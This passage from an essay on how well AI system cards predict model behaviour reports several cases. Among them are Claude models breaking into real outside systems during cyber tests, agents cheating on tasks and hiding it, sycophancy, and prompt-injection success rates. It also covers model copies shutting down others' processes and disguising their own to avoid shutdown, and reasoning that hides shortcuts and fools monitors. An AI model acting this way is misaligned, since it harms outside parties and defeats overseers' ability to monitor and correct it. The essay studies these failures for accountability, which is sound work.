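Access of this kind can answer a question without exposing the whole system. For example, X could let a researcher test whether paying for a checkmark still raises a post's ranking by scoring the same posts twice, once with the author marked as a subscriber and once without. The researcher would need only the two sets of scores. Because the test would run on X's own system, it could also avoid doubt about whether the published code is the code in use. Anthropic could similarly let approved researchers control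 the exact text that enters Fable, search the model's training data for a test's questions and inspect its internal activity on the company's computers.

The public would then have to trust the researchers, and a company that chose them could choose friendly ones. It would be better for a regulator to vet them and for them to be free to publish their conclusions, though not the secrets behind them. Other teams should be able to apply for the same access and repeat the work, since one approved team could make a mistake that nobody else could notice.

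Companies may also resist disclosure requirements. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Digital Services Act, one of which concerned researchers' access to data.

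## System cards compared with behaviour found later

Anyone can compare a system card with behaviour found after its publication, even without access to the model. Testers, reviewers and accidents eventually reveal behaviour that the developer's own tests missed, and readers can then check whether the card gave fair warning of it. This comparison is the most direct evidence available, because nobody has yet tested whether people predict a model's behaviour better after reading its card.

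Comparing system cards with behaviour found later has weaknesses. People usually go back to a card because something went wrong, so they rarely count the risks it judged correctly. Someone who already knows the outcome can also find a hint of it in a 300-page card. It is fairer to ask what a careful reader would have expected at the time, and how strongly. Cards, models and tests also change after release. For example, two days after publishing its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic altered some of the safeguards and rewrote the passages that described them.

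### Claude models in real systems

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. It found a fourth incident in August. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

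In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target.

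In its system card of 9 June, Anthropic had warned that Mythos 5 would "occasionally take reckless or destructive actions in service of user-assigned goals", somewhat more often than Opus 4.8. It added that the model sometimes probed the boundaries of closed test environments. Examples from internal monitoring included a model that worked around a network restriction and another that read an instruction as permitting more than it did. Anthropic found each of these behaviours in less than 0.01 percent of the responses it monitored. It had also warned that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, sometimes took concerning actions to get around obstacles.

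A careful reader could therefore have foreseen the kind of behaviour, but probably not how far it would go. The card's summary called Mythos 5's behaviour "roughly comparable to Opus 4.8", and its examples mostly concerned Anthropic's own systems. The low rates gave no indication of how severe a rare case could be. Of the roughly 141,000 test runs that Anthropic searched first, six involved a break-in, which is about 0.004 percent. (A run contains many responses, so this is not directly comparable with the card's figure.)

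Anthropic later built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident and ran its models through it. In its September assessment, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 39 percent for Opus 4.8, so the two models were not roughly comparable on this test.

However, the test is a slightly unfair check on the card. Anthropic modelled it on something Mythos 5 had already done, so the model was likely to do badly. In a related test of whether models try to escape a closed environment during ordinary programming work, the older Sonnet 4.6 tried in 70 percent of runs and Mythos 5 in 59 percent. Anthropic also does not know how often the conditions that produced the harmful actions occur in normal use.

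Anthropic does not seem to have hidden what it knew. It says its checks before release "did not warn us" of misbehaviour this severe. It had never given a model a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real. One of the four incidents happened in January, but Anthropic did not discover it until August. A law requiring Anthropic to publish everything it knew in June would not have helped readers foresee these incidents, because the company would first have had to run the right test or search its own records.

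Outside testers can find some of what a company misses. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* describes a separate British evaluation in which agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took unauthorised actions online. Anthropic's September assessment does not cover that case.

### Why Mythos 5 did it

Anthropic struggled to explain the behaviour even with full access to the model. In July, the company said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. The model had repeatedly written this in its reasoning. By September, Anthropic regretted relying so heavily on the model's account.

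Its researchers had shown fresh copies of Mythos 5 the responses that the model received from other computers during the incident, one response at a time. The copies judged that 79 percent of the responses probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1 percent of its actions.

The researchers then replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. At one point, when they added signs that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model wrote that the internet might be real rose from about 11 to about 88 percent. But the model was still about as likely to go ahead. It abandoned its original route only when a message stated outright that the system was live on the public internet. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue with the task. An outsider who had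 only the model's written reasoning could easily have accepted the July explanation, as Anthropic did.

A training decision probably contributed. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them on exercises that included impossible tasks, where the model could earn a reward only by accepting failure. The version trained without these exercises behaved slightly worse in Anthropic's tests, but employees found it much more usable, so the company released it. Anthropic now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake.

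The June card contained only a hint of such decisions. As an experiment, Anthropic had asked Mythos Preview to compare a draft of the card's alignment section with the company's internal discussions, and it published the result. Mythos Preview judged the draft honest but noted that staff had expected some of the worse results as a side effect of improving the model in other ways, and that the card didn't give the reasons for those choices. The comment may refer to the missing exercises. If so, Anthropic left out a fact that would have helped readers explain the later incident, though it did not know in June how much that fact would matter.

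### GPT-4o's flattery

An older case shows how a system card can become outdated. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and praised bad ideas, a tendency called sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

OpenAI had published GPT-4o's system card in August 2024, and it announced the April 2025 update in brief release notes. In its May 2025 account of the episode, the company said that results from its standard tests and a trial with users had looked good. None of the tests it used to decide on a release checked for sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

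No reader of the 2024 card could have predicted a change that OpenAI made eight months later. The testers' doubts would have been a useful warning, but the public learned of them only after the update had failed.

### Ranking models by how often they cheat

The previous cases concern whether a card gave warning about one model. Many readers also want to choose between models, so they need to know which company's model behaves better.

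A test published in December 2026 can be used to check whether the cards would have helped. It is part of the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, and it measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

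| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The differences at the top are less reliable than they look, because each figure is an average over 25 scenarios. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4 percent, which is more than the gap between Astra and Fable. But a single scenario could not explain the gap between 8 and 51 percent, and someone choosing a model would want to know about that gap.

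A reader probably couldn't have worked out this ranking from the companies' own cards. Each developer chose and ran the tests it reported, so a cheating rate from one company's test can't be compared with a rate from another's. The June card does compare Claude with other companies' models, using an automated auditing tool called Petri, and Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 behaved better than its rivals' models. A reader who relied on this would have wrongly expected Claude to come first in Gray Swan's test too. The two results aren't fully comparable, however, because Petri covers many kinds of misbehaviour and both companies had released newer models by December.

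Knowing which company made a model is not enough either, since two of Google's models are far apart in the table. Transparency scores also would not have helped, because Google outscored OpenAI in the 2025 index.

Other studies of cheating show how much a result depends on the tester. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that the US standards institute NIST had found cheating in only 0.3 percent of its records from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems. Kouremetis had 22 models attempt 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every attempt. Without an instruction against cheating, the models passed in 41.5 percent of attempts but solved the task honestly in only 26.1 percent, so they passed by cheating in about 15 percent. That figure leaves out attempts in which a model cheated and still failed. The two studies covered different models, and Kouremetis may also have looked harder.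 NIST cautioned that its figures show what its tool detected and are not an "absolute claim about the behavior of any model".

Kouremetis also points out that Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported a near-perfect score on Cybench without an audit for cheating. All but one of the 22 models in his study cheated, so readers of the card could not tell how much of the score reflected skill.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, also reports cheating in all of the institute's tests of what models can do. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8 percent came from a different test, so nobody can tell from these two numbers how much of the difference is due to the model.

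Gray Swan avoids much of this trouble by giving every model the same tasks and keeping them private so that developers can't train on them. But it also supplies tests to Anthropic, so it is not a complete outsider. A regulator could ask all developers to report results on a few shared tests of this kind, alongside results from their own tests.

### One risk, several answers

Readers can struggle to compare models even within a single card. The hospital manager's question about hidden instructions in emails is an example. The June card's section on prompt injection describes an agent that has to summarise an email containing a hidden instruction to send out private messages. Anthropic calls Fable 5 its most robust generally available model against such attacks, and the card's summary mentions a record result on an outside test.

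The detailed results are more mixed. This is how often attacks succeeded with Anthropic's safeguards switched on and the models reasoning before they answered:

| What the model was doing | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.41% | 2.09% |
| Operating a computer | 0.46% | 5.11% |
| Browsing the web | 6.5% | 0.5% |

Mythos 5 did better than the older model in the first two settings but 13 times worse in the third. If the manager planned to let Fable 5 read email in a web browser, the browsing result, on page 97, would be the most relevant. She might well have stopped at the summary and chosen the worse model for her purpose.

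She would also have needed to know which safeguards were running. Anthropic had developed an improved set that stopped every attack in the browsing test, and it said it planned to introduce them, but the card did not give a date. Until those safeguards were in place, the right forecast was closer to 6.5 percent than to zero, at least for attacks as strong as those in the test. Real attackers usually can't practise against the exact system they target, so attacks in her inbox might have succeeded much less often.

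Comparing this card with earlier or later ones is also hard, because Anthropic periodically replaces the web pages and attacks in its browsing test with harder ones as newer models learn to resist the old ones. This keeps the test informative, but a higher attack success rate in the next card could mean either a weaker model or stronger attacks. Anthropic partly solves this by also running its older models on the new version, as it did here with Opus 4.8, but readers can't run the test on a competitor's model.

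### What redaction hid

The comparisons so far have been between a system card and later events. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has instead compared Anthropic's public documents with material that Anthropic kept out of them. Its reviews are a rare chance to check whether redaction changes what a reader should conclude.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a longer companion to the system cards. It argues that the risk of a catastrophe caused by misaligned models was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using the company's internal version of the report.

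Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but they thought it was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and gave less credit to the safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

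Someone who read only the public version could have reached the same conclusion as Jurkovic and colleagues while trusting the monitoring too much. The reason the risk is low matters for predicting future risk. If it is low because models lack certain abilities, it may rise with the next release, whereas good monitoring might continue to work for a while. The redactions therefore made the public version more reassuring than the full one, at least about monitoring. The review was fairly light and based only on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but made no redactions to it.

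METR had much more access for its next study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it could help other developers move faster.

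In the accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's reviewers agreed that July's models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold for such risk. In the June card, Anthropic had described Mythos 5 as well below the level of its human engineers and said that METR's testing was consistent with this. Both statements can be true, since a warning threshold can be lower than the level of a human engineer. But the later one is less reassuring, and the public can see only a minority of the best evidence for judging it.

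Redaction does not always make this much difference. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) studied AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerned Opus 4.6, also drew on an unredacted version and found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly.

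Readers can't tell whether a redaction hides an unimportant trade secret or the main reason for doubt. For its assessments in November, METR had the right to tell readers whether its findings depended significantly on redacted material, which an independent reviewer can do without revealing the secret. Under SB 53, by contrast, the developer describes its own redactions and does not have to say whether they would change a reader's conclusions.

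### What only the developer could report

Despite their failures, system cards contribute facts that outsiders could hardly have discovered, some of them embarrassing to the company.

In the June system card, Anthropic described a faulty setup in which many copies of Mythos 5 worked on mathematics problems in the same workspace. Some copies shut down others' processes, and some disguised their own to keep them from being shut down. Anthropic also reported that the model's written reasoning on a card puzzle became almost unreadable near the end of training, and that measurements of its internal activity sometimes indicated that it recognised an action as wrong while taking it. A customer would have had little chance of discovering any of this by sending the model messages.

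The August risk report disclosed more. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* has one section heading about training directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and another about agents that worked unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. These events happened inside the company, so even someone with the model's weights could not have reconstructed them.

Google made perhaps the most useful disclosure of this kind in October 2026, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. During one training run, it meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts on its tasks, but accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. The model then discussed its shortcuts openly 61 percent less often, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Someone who monitored only the reasoning might have wrongly thought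 that the training was working.

Outsiders with the finished model might have noticed that it concealed some shortcuts, but they could not have traced this to a misplaced penalty, because only Google could compare the model's behaviour with and without the mistake. The disclosure is therefore one of the few that help readers explain a model's behaviour.

Knowing about Google's mistake also helps readers interpret other companies' cards. If a developer reports that its new model rarely writes that it is cheating, they can ask whether the model cheats less or has only stopped mentioning it, and whether the developer checked what the model did as well as what it wrote. The same question applies to Mythos 5. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the record of the worst incident in the July disclosure, the monitor let most of the model's actions pass because the model had written that everything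 was simulated.
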